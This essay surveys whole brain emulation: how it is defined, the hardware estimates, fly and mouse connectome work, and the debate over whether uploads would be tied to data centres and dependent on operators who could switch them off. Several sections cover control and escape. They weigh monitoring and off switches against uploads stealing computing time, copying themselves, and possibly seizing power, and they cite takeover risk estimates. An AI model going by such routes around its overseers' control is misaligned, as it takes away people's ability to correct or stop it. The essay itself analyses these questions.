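# Running a human brain emulation: the hardware it would need, and whether it would be immobile and dependent on human operators

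## What it means to run a human brain on a computer

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its internal workings as well as its behaviour. To make one, researchers would preserve a brain, image it finely enough to see the junctions between its cells, use the images and recordings of living brains to work out how each part acts on the others, and run the resulting model as software. A good enough emulation of a person's brain would remember what that person remembered and choose as they would have chosen. People usually call such a program an upload. Nobody has made one, so claims about how an upload would live are inferences from neuroscience and existing computers.

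### Emulation, simulation and upload

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, provides the usual definitions. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal chain of cause and effect that produces them, at some chosen level of detail.

They also give a formal version. Take a system with a state x(t) that receives an input I and produces an output O, so that

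x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own update rule F, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same as the first system's rule, f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Two systems can therefore agree on every output anyone has checked while following quite different rules, so they may not agree on the next one.

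(Taken strictly, no model of a brain could meet even the weaker standard. Brains are very probably chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting state would grow until the two histories parted. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might have done, if not exactly what it would have done.)

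*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulating a person's brain from imitating the person, using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could pick up the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory itself or report that it was gone.

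Language models are not brain emulations, but even specialists are not entirely consistent about whether to call them brain simulators. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, told the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, that they are "in a sense" brain simulators, but he writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that they are not, because their architecture is not a brain's.

A model can be an emulation without being an accurate one. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, and would measure its faithfulness after it is built by comparing its predictions with the living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "person emulation" for a model accurate enough to produce the mind of a particular individual. An upload is a person emulation when it is running.

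How fine the detail must be is an open question, and it causes much of the disagreement about hardware. One hypothesis in the 2008 roadmap is that people could emulate a brain without understanding how the whole brain works, which makes the project look more feasible. Under this hypothesis, a complete record of the parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment would be enough. The people running an upload could have a working mind on their computer while understanding little about why it thinks as it does.

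### What the computer does in a tenth of a millisecond

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals from other neurons. When its voltage passes a threshold, it fires a nerve impulse, or spike, which travels down a fibre to the neuron's synapses, its junctions with other cells. The impulse slightly raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. Experience changes the strength of synapses, so an emulation that could continue learning would have to keep updating those strengths.

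A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 per neuron. The synapse count is much less certain than the neuron count. Schons describes an average of 600 synapses per neuron as five to ten times too low, which would put the total between about 260 and 520 trillion.

The simplest model of a neuron in common use is called leaky integrate-and-fire. It treats the cell as a single point with a voltage V that drifts back towards a resting value unless something disturbs it. A typical program advances in time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and at each step it computes, for every neuron,

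new V = V + (Δt/τ)(V_rest − V) + Σ w_j,

where Δt is the step, τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away, and the sum runs over the synapses at which an impulse has just arrived, each with its own strength w_j (negative if the synapse is inhibitory). If the new voltage is over the threshold, the program records a spike, resets the neuron, and schedules the spike's arrival at every synapse downstream after a suitable delay. If the model can learn, the program also adjusts the strengths. Then it does the whole thing again, 10,000 times for each second of the brain's life.

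A clock-driven simulation updates every neuron and synapse at every step, even where nothing has happened. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when an impulse reaches it, which saves a great deal of work because most synapses in a brain are quiet at any given moment. More elaborate models add work by splitting each neuron into compartments or tracking the channels that let charged atoms through its membrane. Schons estimates that even a single digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of parameters, and that a detailed one has millions.

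The brain model also needs incoming signals that represent light, sound and touch, and a body for its outgoing signals to control. The body may be a robot or a software simulation.

### The hardware terms

Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point) per second. Memory capacity is how much data the machine can hold ready for use. In a brain model, most of that data is the state of the synapses. Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read or write per second. It matters because the chip must fetch a synapse's strength from memory before using it in a calculation.

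Large simulations run on accelerator chips, which do thousands of similar calculations at the same time. Most of these chips are graphics processors, or GPUs. A machine's size can be measured in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each that would match it.

Computing speed and memory have to be estimated separately, because they can require different numbers of chips. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of all the neurons in a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip can calculate that fast, but it holds only 288 gigabytes, so the memory alone requires four to seven chips, which must then spend time passing impulses to one another. Estimates for a human brain vary by many orders of magnitude. Schons estimates that a model with very simple neurons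 would need about 20,000 GPUs.

An emulation runs in real time if it takes one second to compute one second of brain activity. In 2024, a team at Fudan University ran a human-scale model, with largely guessed wiring, at 1/120th of that speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate.

### How far the field has got

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its wiring in some ten individuals. Models of it with simulated bodies reproduce basic behaviours, but there is still no worm emulation, as critics of brain emulation often point out. The obstacle is a lack of data rather than of computing power. To set a model's parameters, researchers want recordings of every neuron's activity. The best recordings capture about half of the neurons in a worm held still and, according to Schons, less than a third in one that is free to crawl,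 because the animal bends and swings its head too fast for the tracking software.

Most of the recent excitement concerns the fruit fly. In 2024 researchers completed a map of one adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. A group at Berkeley ran it as a network of integrate-and-fire neurons, which responded plausibly to simulated sugar. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected that network to a simulated fly body, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to do the same with a mouse within two years.

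The way the system works does not support the claim that a fly has been uploaded. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds through a few neurons that the team picked by hand. Those neurons in effect signal commands such as "forward" or "left", and controllers trained beforehand to imitate real flies produce the walking movements. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, a critical essay, points out that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and leave the video looking much the same. It compares a real emulation to software that reproduces an old games console's circuits and can therefore correctly run any game for that console, including games the programmers never tried.

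Eon's fly lacked a nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, where much of the control of the legs takes place. Maps that include the nerve cord now exist for both sexes. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the male map in September, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Members of the public soon made demonstrations of it playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined these and found that in most of those with available source code, the wiring was not running a full loop from sensation to movement.

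Two preprints from the autumn of 2026 describe rigorous attempts to run a fly connectome in a simulated body, but their findings conflict. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the female map without any training. Their virtual flies reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. That figure fell to 18% when they scrambled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, and to 2% when they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off.

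Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, then rebuilt that set-up and traced the navigation to a rule the experimenters had written by hand. The network supplied the rule with a single number, roughly how attractive the current smell was. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, since scrambling the network would also spoil that number. But if Muñoz Arias is right, the network's output only measured the smell's attractiveness, and the rule steered the fly. In his own runs of the male and female maps, sugar made the fly extend its proboscis and a leg resisted being pushed, but the fly could not hold itself upright and tipped over on six legs. Coordinated walking and stable flight appeared only when he added engineered controllers for the network to command.

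Simulations built from the fly's wiring maps, the most complete for any adult animal with a brain this complex, have so far reproduced reflexes and command signals but not a whole fly. It is also unclear how far success with flies would carry over to people. Mineault notes that fly brains differ little between individuals and have their function built into the wiring, whereas learning shapes much more of the mammalian cortex. An upload of a particular person would have to preserve what that person has learned.

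In mice the work is still piecemeal. The largest block densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reported in 2025 that a team had used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team built the simulation from databases of cell types and connections, so it represents mouse cortex in general rather than the cortex of a particular mouse.

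No one has scanned a whole human brain at the level of synapses, let alone emulated one. The largest human sample is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. When the 2025 report came out, people had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 identified cells. In May 2026, the Allen Institute estimated that an emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish was three to eight years away. It estimated that a human emulation was probably a few decades away and would need something like an entire data centre to run.

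Zanichelli and colleagues count memory capacity and the links between chips among the obstacles to emulating a mammal's brain, but they call the shortage of data more fundamental. A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells on either side. Recordings of activity could fill in some of that, but no method records every neuron of a mammal's brain, and according to the 2025 report none is likely to in the foreseeable future. Researchers would have to infer what a person's neurons do from what they look like, which they currently can't do. Anyone arguing about the machine an upload would run on is assuming that this problem has been solved.

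### Can it move, can it last, can it act?

Biologists call an animal sessile if it lives fixed in one place, as a barnacle does. The word also fits a machine that fills a building and draws its power from the grid. The upload running on that machine might still be mobile, because it could steer a robot on another continent or move around a simulated house.

Dependence is different from immobility. An upload is dependent to the extent that it needs others to supply power, cooling, repairs, spare parts, money or permission to run. Its operators are the people who own, power, repair and control the machine it runs on.

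Three questions about an upload need separate answers: whether its computer can move, whether the computer can keep running without people, and whether the upload can act without its operators' consent. Knowing that the computer is enormous doesn't settle all three. A computer in a bunker with its own reactor and repair robots would be immobile but wouldn't need people. One the size of a suitcase could travel the world but would still stop running without a charger. An upload that relied on its operators for all its power might, given a network connection, do a good deal they had never agreed to, at least until they noticed.

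On one view, an upload would be tied to a large installation that people must power and repair, and they could choose to shut it down. On another view, it would be software that could copy itself, move between machines and act through networks and robots, so the size of any one computer would do little to confine it.

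## The case that an upload would be fixed in place and dependent on people

The idea that an upload would be stuck in one building and dependent on whoever runs the building appears in forum comments, economics blogs, essays by supporters of brain emulation and a few academic papers. Nobody seems to have published it as a complete argument, so the five steps below reconstruct the strongest version these sources allow.

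1. A faithful emulation of a human brain needs a machine the size of a data centre.
2. A machine of that size cannot move.
3. It needs steady power, cooling, repairs and spare parts, and people supply them.
4. Whoever supplies them can slow, pause or end the upload.
5. So the upload cannot act for long without its operators, or against them.

Steps 1 to 3 are engineering claims that someone could check against the hardware's parts list and power use. People do the repairs in data centres now, but that could change without anyone redesigning the computer. Step 4 is partly an engineering claim, that the off switch works, and partly a claim about who controls it. Step 5 is an inference.

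The argument depends mostly on two jumps in that inference. The first is from "the machine cannot move" to "the upload cannot act", and the second is from "the upload needs people" to "the upload must obey its present operators". A reader could accept every engineering claim in the list and still reject both.

An upload that needed a huge machine would depend on people more than one that could run on a small machine. A huge machine costs more to run and is harder to hide, and few other machines could run the upload. A small machine wouldn't by itself make an upload independent of people.

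### How big the machine is and who looks after it

The most detailed defence of the data-centre claim is a comment under *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a forum dialogue in which Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and others discussed a plan to upload people before 2040. A researcher known as davidad proposed the plan because he wanted uploaded scientists to work on AI safety at high speed. The commenter, jbash, doubted that anyone could afford to run them.

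jbash started from the computer that probably ran GPT-4, a large language model of the time, and guessed that it used four A100 chips (the Nvidia generation before the H100) and cost about $100,000. The comment then multiplied this by 1,000 because a brain has more synapses than the model has adjustable weights, by 2 for the variety of synapses, by 5 for continuous learning, by 2 for the complexity of each synapse, by 10 for delays in moving data around, and by 1.5 for a simulated body and surroundings. The result is 300,000 such computers, or 1.2 million chips drawing 300 megawatts. Purpose-built hardware might cut that tenfold, to 240 cubic metres (about the volume of a good-sized flat), 30 megawatts and $3 billion. For that money, jbash thought, ten people in an office would be a better buy, or even a hundred.

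Most of these multipliers are guesses, and one was wrong. Another commenter pointed out that the ratio of synapses to weights was more like 100 or 200, and jbash admitted to being off by a factor of ten. The correction reduces the purpose-built machine to about 24 cubic metres, 3 megawatts and $300 million. That would fit in a shipping container if one ignores the cooling, as jbash did, but it would still use as much electricity as a couple of thousand homes. So by jbash's own method, it seems doubtful that the machine would be immobile, but it would clearly still need a large outside supply of power.

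A third commenter in the thread compared the 2008 roadmap's estimates with a figure for all the computing power in the world. On those figures, the world's computers could have run fewer than 10,000 emulations if simple spiking neurons are enough, and at most one if the model needs the next level of detail. The count is out of date because the world has added much more computing power since then. But it shows why scarcity would matter to an upload. If few machines can run it, each has a known owner and the upload has few places to go.

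The need for upkeep is less controversial. Ulrich, who writes for Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, accepts in *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds* that emulated people would need electricity, materials for making hardware, and temperatures that don't melt their chips. Whether humans must provide these is a separate question. One participant in the 2023 dialogue thought that managing failures, repairs and replacement parts would be among the hardest tasks in the uploading project to automate, and that doing so would take something close to a superintelligence able to maintain a fleet of robots unaided. The participant was discussing factories full of microscopes, so the point applies to data centres only by analogy.

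An upload might also be bad at looking after itself. *Questioning Computationalism*, an essay on theories of mind, describes a thought experiment that it credits to Sahil, a sceptic about such theories. Aliens secretly scan a man lying in bed and run a perfect simulation of him and his room. His instincts for staying alive now protect only his simulated body. When he feels hot, he opens the simulated window, which does nothing to cool the alien computer. If the computer overheats, it will stop working, and so will he.

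The essay's author replies that people can simply tell the upload about its real hardware. Sahil agrees that an upload could learn to care for that hardware but expects it to be harder than that. Even a well-informed upload would need readings from the machine's sensors and some control over its cooling, and at first the operators would decide whether to provide them.

### From "cannot move" to "cannot act"

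Taken literally, this step fails for ordinary people. A prisoner with a phone can do much more than a prisoner without one, even though neither can leave. The step needs the added premise that everything the upload does in the outside world passes through a connection its operators control. The upload's confinement then comes from the operators' control of that connection and has little to do with the size of the machine.

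Wong (2024), also writing for Carboncopies, considers it almost 100% certain that no emulation will take over the world. *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity* argues that anger fades, and that a person with centuries to spare would rather spend them at the beach than plotting. Wong adds that copies cost money to power and maintain, so an upload set on destruction would "light up like a beacon on the map" through its electricity use and computer purchases. The exception would be an upload in one of the world's few very large data centres, which Wong describes as constantly monitored.

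Wong never claims that uploads are immobile, and his argument doesn't depend on it. The argument works best against an upload that is trying to grow or multiply. One that stays the same size would draw about the same power whether its activity was harmless or harmful. His exception also covers data centres, where an upload that needed one would run. There, the reassurance depends entirely on how good the monitoring is, and he offers no evidence that it is good.

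### From "needs people" to "must obey these people"

A patient on a ventilator needs the hospital staff constantly but doesn't have to obey them, because the law forbids them to switch the machine off as a punishment. A person can therefore be totally dependent on others and still have a good deal of freedom. How much freedom they have depends on who else could supply what they need and how free the current supplier is to refuse.

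Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs in order to flourish, can get it only from A, and A is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. B becomes less vulnerable as the number of independent suppliers rises, as what B needs becomes less important, or as rules limit A's freedom to refuse.

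The definition gives a mixed result for an upload. Power and repairs are essential. Having many suppliers helps only if they can replace one another, and a data centre's suppliers mostly cannot. An upload might rely on a power company, a chip maker, a landlord and a repair crew. If each of them can stop the machine alone, the upload is vulnerable to all four. A second data centre whose operator would host the upload would help much more, but the upload may need a machine so large that no such data centre exists.

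The economist Bryan Caplan makes the most forthright case that uploads would be obedient. He was arguing with another economist, Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes a society of brain emulations, or "ems". Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves. He argues that most humans wouldn't see them as human, and that they wouldn't count as human under the law either. At the start, humans would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, so they could pick docile people.

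Copying would also tell owners exactly how hard an em could work. They could run a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives, see what those achieved, and then threaten every other copy with pain unless it did as well. Caplan sees little reason for human control to slip later on, since owners would have bred their ems for docility much as farmers breed animals. (He doesn't think ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humanity.)

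Caplan's argument doesn't require a large machine, and would apply even if owners kept their ems on a laptop. He argues that ems would obey because of selection, threats and a lack of legal rights. If he is right, uploads that need people would also obey them, for reasons unrelated to power and cooling. If the law did protect uploads, or if the people scanned turned out to be stubborn, obedience would depend more on control of the power supply.

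Hanson (2016), in *Caplan Debate Status*, replied that he had read up on the economics of slavery and still couldn't find a rationale for the claim that all ems would be slaves. Caplan answered that he had said most, not all. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, objected that an owner who checked on the ems once a day would see them only once every three or four years of their time. He compared this to overseeing sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries.

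McCluskey's objection depends on ems running more than a thousand times faster than people. The first uploads probably wouldn't run that fast, given that the Fudan team's human-scale model ran at 1/120th of real time. An operator could watch a slow upload at least as closely as they could watch any employee.

Operators must also be able to keep control of their computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. The same condition applies to the claim that whoever supplies the machine can stop the upload, because cutting the power to one building achieves little if the upload has already stolen time on somebody else's machines.

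### Any upload, or only the first ones

The strong version of the argument, which covers every future upload, needs a permanent limit on engineering. Physics doesn't impose one, since a human brain already does the same work inside a skull. jbash comes closest to arguing for such a limit, observing in a comment that chips are flat, their parts can't shrink much further, and the wires between them aren't shrinking at all. An affordable upload would need dense, three-dimensional hardware that people have been trying to build for decades. But jbash claimed only that nobody would be mass-producing such hardware by 2040.

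*Feasible Mind Uploading* (2014), a book chapter, argues that general-purpose computers are convenient for emulating brains because researchers can easily change the model, but that a mature emulation would need hardware suited to it. Later uploads may therefore run on different machines from the first, which also weakens the strong version of the case.

Ulrich goes further and imagines some emulated people living in virtual worlds, caring mainly about the upkeep of their computers, and others, whom he calls "mechanical people", living in mobile robot bodies. Both groups need energy and materials, but in his account they get these for themselves from solar arrays and asteroid mines, so their permanent need for electricity doesn't make them permanently dependent on people. He also mentions Joe Strout's suggestion that uploads might one day maintain habitats for the remaining biological humans,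 who would then depend on the uploads. This is speculation about a distant future, and Ulrich doesn't explain how the first uploads would get there.

The modest version, which applies only to the first uploads, is much easier to defend. It assumes that they run on hardware something like today's, in buildings with human staff. Caplan's point about initial control is also strongest here, because the people who paid for the scan would decide when the upload first woke and what it could reach. It is unclear how long this early period would last. Better chips, better repair robots, or a court ruling that gave uploads rights could end it.

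### An upload that runs only while someone pays

Even if nobody wanted to control an upload, it could still depend on people to pay for its hardware. If it needed 20,000 GPUs, as in Schons's estimate for very simple neurons, and each rented for about $2 an hour, running it would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. The upload would run only as long as a sponsor thought it was worth the money.

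An upload could avoid this by earning enough to pay for its own computing, but that would be hard. At normal human speed, each hour of its work would require $40,000 of computing, and even expensive lawyers charge far less than that. So it would need a patron who wanted this particular person to exist, such as a research funder, a government or a very rich family. If the payments stopped, the upload could still be preserved, because storing a saved copy costs much less than running it. But a saved copy can't do anything, so it couldn't ask anyone to restart it.

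Progress in hardware would weaken this version of the case more than any other. If the cost fell a thousandfold, to $40 an hour, a skilled upload could earn enough to pay for its own hardware and choose who hosts it.

### Reassurance for people, vulnerability for uploads

People care about this argument partly because some fear uploads. In a 2016 post on Econlib, Caplan reported that Hanson had admitted in a debate that he thought there was a 30% chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson replied in the comments that he had meant at most 30%. People who take that risk seriously would be reassured if uploads were confined to large buildings and could be switched off.

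For the upload, the off switch is the problem. Chomanski describes emulated people as existing "entirely at the mercy of their creators", and quotes Sandberg's warning that anybody with access to the system could erase or alter them, or copy them without their knowledge. He compares them to very small children, except that an upload might have an adult's mind and stay in that condition for its whole existence. Nor could a newly created mind have agreed to any of this beforehand. (If the upload counts as the same person who went into the scanner, Chomanski notes, that person could have arranged protection in advance.)

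Chomanski tests the ethics with a story. A genie offers Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a person, who will carry an implant that lets Balthasar change their moods and intelligence, or kill them, at the press of a button. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone reliably acts justly, but not in one where people enjoy cruelty. In the real world, the answer depends on what would stop Balthasar, and whoever controls the button after him, from abusing it.

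Sandberg proposed giving uploads legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body, perhaps along with encryption and tamper-resistant machines. Chomanski objects that the people enforcing those laws would be no more trustworthy than the people the laws were meant to restrain. He prefers competition, in which uploads would spend part of their earnings on rival protection companies, or choose which country to be citizens of, and leave if they were treated badly. The companies might monitor energy use to find secret laboratories holding captive uploads. Wong hopes that much the same signal would expose a dangerous upload.

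Chomanski's market assumes that uploads have income to spend. At $40,000 an hour to run, the first uploads almost certainly wouldn't have any, so those most dependent on their operators would also be least able to buy protection from them.

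## The case that uploads would be mobile, numerous and independent

Robin Hanson, Caplan's opponent in the argument over slavery, expects uploads to pay for their own computing out of their wages. He first made the case in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an article in the futurist magazine *Extropy*, and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). In both, uploads copy themselves in huge numbers, travel as data and do most of the world's work, including maintaining the computers they run on.

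### A worker who can be copied

Hanson's 1994 argument depends on the order in which technologies arrive. If computers match the brain's power and researchers learn to model its small parts before anyone can write software as capable as a person, human labour would still be valuable, and uploads could supply it. Hanson thinks an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad, but that crude fingers and eyes or ears would be enough for it to write novels or do mathematics for money. Investors would then have a reason to pay for uploads. He calls the day this investment begins the "dawn".

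Copying would make the change fast. Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and considers an offer to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have none of her possessions but all her training, so it could begin work at once. If lawyers earn enough, the copy could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Uploads who accept this reasoning would keep copying themselves until wages fell to the lowest level that any one capable upload would accept. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of the same upload.

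Hanson described where wages end up in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* His description amounts to

w = h + T/n + e,

where w is the wage, h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one upload for the job, n is the number of copies that share the training, and e is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the work. A human lawyer's training produces one lawyer. With a million copies, T/n is close to zero and the wage is not much more than the hardware cost.

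The upload population could grow as fast as factories could build computers. In Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson explains that this would speed up the whole economy. At present, people can build machines faster than they can raise and train workers, so each additional machine adds less than the one before. An upload economy could manufacture the workers too. In his book, Hanson estimates that such an economy would double every few weeks, based partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods. That looks optimistic for computers, since a factory for advanced chips takes years to build.

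### Speed, bodies and travel

Hanson also expects uploads to think much faster than people. In *Scales*, a chapter of the book, he notes that nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could compute within 10,000 of those switching cycles whether a neuron fires, the emulation could run about a million times faster than a brain.

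He adds that energy and cooling must be cheap enough. The estimate is a ceiling set by the fastest components, and it leaves out the time chips spend fetching data from memory. The Fudan team's human-scale model ran more than a hundred million times slower than that ceiling.

Because a brain works in parallel, Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to be roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. A fast upload would cost more per hour but about the same per thought. A slow one would cost little per hour, and he suggests that uploads could retire by slowing down. If running an upload at normal speed cost $40,000 an hour, running it at a thousandth of that speed would cost $40 an hour. On today's chips the saving would be smaller, because even a slow upload must store the state of every synapse, unless many slow uploads took turns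 on one machine.

The body size that suits an upload also depends on how fast its mind runs. A leg half as long can swing twice as often with its foot moving no faster, so a mind running at twice the normal speed suits a body half the normal height. In 1994 Hanson calculated that an upload about 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times faster than a person while using 16 watts. It would get hot enough to glow in air, so it might prefer to live underwater. The typical upload in the book runs about a thousand times faster than a person, and its natural body would be a millimetre or two tall.

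Hanson's version of a mobile upload is the most literal, but it has the least support. He assumed that a brain model needs 10^15 bits (125 terabytes) of fast memory, the combined memory of more than 1,500 H100s, and he put it in a head about a millimetre high. He relied on the engineer Eric Drexler's designs for computers with molecule-sized moving parts, which nobody has built.

His other proposal needs no such technology. The brain could stay in one place and control a distant body over a fast connection. The limit is the signal delay, which in the book should be shorter than the upload's reaction time. If a person's reaction time is about a tenth of a second, an upload running s times faster than a person can act comfortably at a distance of up to

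d = (c × 0.1 seconds) / 2s,

where c is the speed of light and the 2 allows for the signal's return. For an upload a thousand times faster than a person, d is 15 kilometres, the figure Hanson gives for meetings in virtual reality. At human speed, it is 15,000 kilometres, which covers most of the Earth. A slow early upload could therefore work through a robot on another continent, while a fast one could hardly work outside its own city.

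To travel further, an upload could send its state over a communication line to another suitable computer, without moving any hardware. Hanson thinks many uploads would be nervous about this. A pirate who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working, so without strong cryptography an upload might prefer a physical body with a skull rigged to self-destruct. Carrying the hardware would be safer but tedious, because an hour's drive would feel like six weeks to an upload running a thousand times faster than a person.

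### Hot cities full of hardware

Hanson imagines most of the hardware in fixed buildings. He told io9 to picture "a few huge tall hot cities packed dense with computer hardware". Some uploads would have robot bodies for jobs such as assembling and cleaning, but most would work at virtual desks and spend their leisure in virtual reality.

Uploads would crowd together partly for the same reasons people do. In the chapter *Clumping*, Hanson notes that a city today with twice the population of another tends to be about 10% more productive per person. Uploads would gain from being close to one another and to their tools, and fast uploads would suffer from signal delays if they spread out. Uploads could also meet without moving their brains, so their cities could grow without the traffic jams that limit ours.

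A building full of computers gives off a great deal of heat, which might seem to limit the size of such a city. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, argues that it doesn't. He expects future computers to use "reversible" designs, which waste less energy on each operation the more slowly they run. Suppose a city has N processors, each running at speed s. Together they do V = Ns units of work at a cost of

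C = pN + qNs²,

where p is the price of a processor and q sets the cost of energy and cooling. The cost per unit of work is C/V = p/s + qs. This is lowest when p = qs², and at that speed the city spends as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. Hanson infers that pipes carrying coolant would fill about half the city's volume.

Branching cooling pipes, laid out a little like blood vessels, could reach every part of the city. Each time the city doubled in volume, the share taken up by pipes would rise by the same amount. The value of what a city produces grows faster than that, so a bigger city could always afford its pipes if it had plenty of cool air or water nearby. The equal split between hardware and cooling applies only to reversible computers, which Hanson expected to take over after about 2035 and which data centres do not use now.

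Hanson's cities are as immobile as any data centre, so he accepts the claim that the machine can't move. He even strengthens it, because the cities are far larger than a data centre and need a lot of coolant.

### Who keeps the cities running

He disagrees with the case for dependence about who would do the upkeep. In the book, uploads have replaced humans in most jobs, and the chapter *Infrastructure* describes upload cities whose heat, pressure and chemicals could be dangerous to people. Humans would have to stay out of most of these places, so uploads in robot bodies would have to do the repairs, and a human owner couldn't easily walk in to switch anything off.

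Even so, each upload would depend on others because it would have to rent its hardware. Hanson wrote in 1994 that copies that run out of money could be "evicted" from their brains and bodies. In Overcoming Bias' *Em City By Combo Auction*, he imagines residents bidding for a place in the city. Each bid would state how much space, power and cooling they want, and how much delay and expense they would accept when moving hardware in or out. By Chomanski's definition, such an upload is less vulnerable than one with a single operator, because it has many possible landlords.

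The same market is supposed to protect uploads from slavery. An owner's profit is what an upload earns minus what it costs to run, or w − h in the equation above. Once copying has pushed wages down to roughly the cost of hardware, an owner makes little profit. This answers part of Caplan's argument, but only after uploads have become numerous. If the first upload could earn far more than it cost to run, owning it would be very profitable. Low wages also would not deter an owner who wanted something other than money.

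### Copying and speed as sources of power

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest essay about Hanson's book, reduces the case to two properties. Uploads may think much faster than people, and they may be easy to copy. If both are true, one uploaded brain could become a huge population of very fast thinkers, and humanity probably couldn't keep up. Hanson expects some humans to live comfortably on their investments, but the essay argues that the uploads would find a way to take that income too. It also points out that a few large bombs could destroy nearly the whole population of the fixed cities.

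Caplan also took the speed seriously. In a post on Econlib, he calculated that if each generation of uploads had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over one human year would be about 40%. The sum assumes about 100 generations in that year, since 1 − 0.995^100 is roughly 0.4. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope and had never told anyone not to worry. Almost all of the risk in Caplan's sum comes from the speed. At human speed, a generation would last for years and the yearly risk would be well under 0.5%. (Caplan's expectation of docile uploads doesn't contradict this. In another Econlib post, he says humans would stay in charge if the new minds were psychologically like robots, but probably not if they were psychologically human.)

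Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes about "digital people", a category that includes uploads, on his blog Cold Takes. In *Digital People FAQ*, he describes them sitting in virtual offices with a browser and a keyboard, answering emails and making video calls. He argues that they could also operate robots, because people can generally learn to control implants. He expects digital people to become the world's dominant political and military force because of their numbers and speed. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he treats their lack of human bodies as only a minor limit on their economic effect.

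Karnofsky is more explicit than Hanson about the early period. In his example, tens of thousands of digital people live on a privately owned server and continue to exist only if its owner chooses to run them. The law protects them. Each has full legal rights and a prepaid contract that lasts until at least 100 years after the birth of the person they were copied from. Karnofsky says he has skewed this story towards optimism. He thinks that if server owners could run whatever they liked, people might experiment on digital people or force them to work. His digital people start out much as the case for dependence describes, except that regulators have anticipated the problem.

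### The first upload and the millionth

The case for independent uploads depends on hardware continuing to get cheaper and on emulations working without most of the brain's fine detail. Uploads must also be able to control robots, have or gain legal and economic standing, and still have paid work to do. Some of these conditions matter mainly for a large population, while others would matter from the start.

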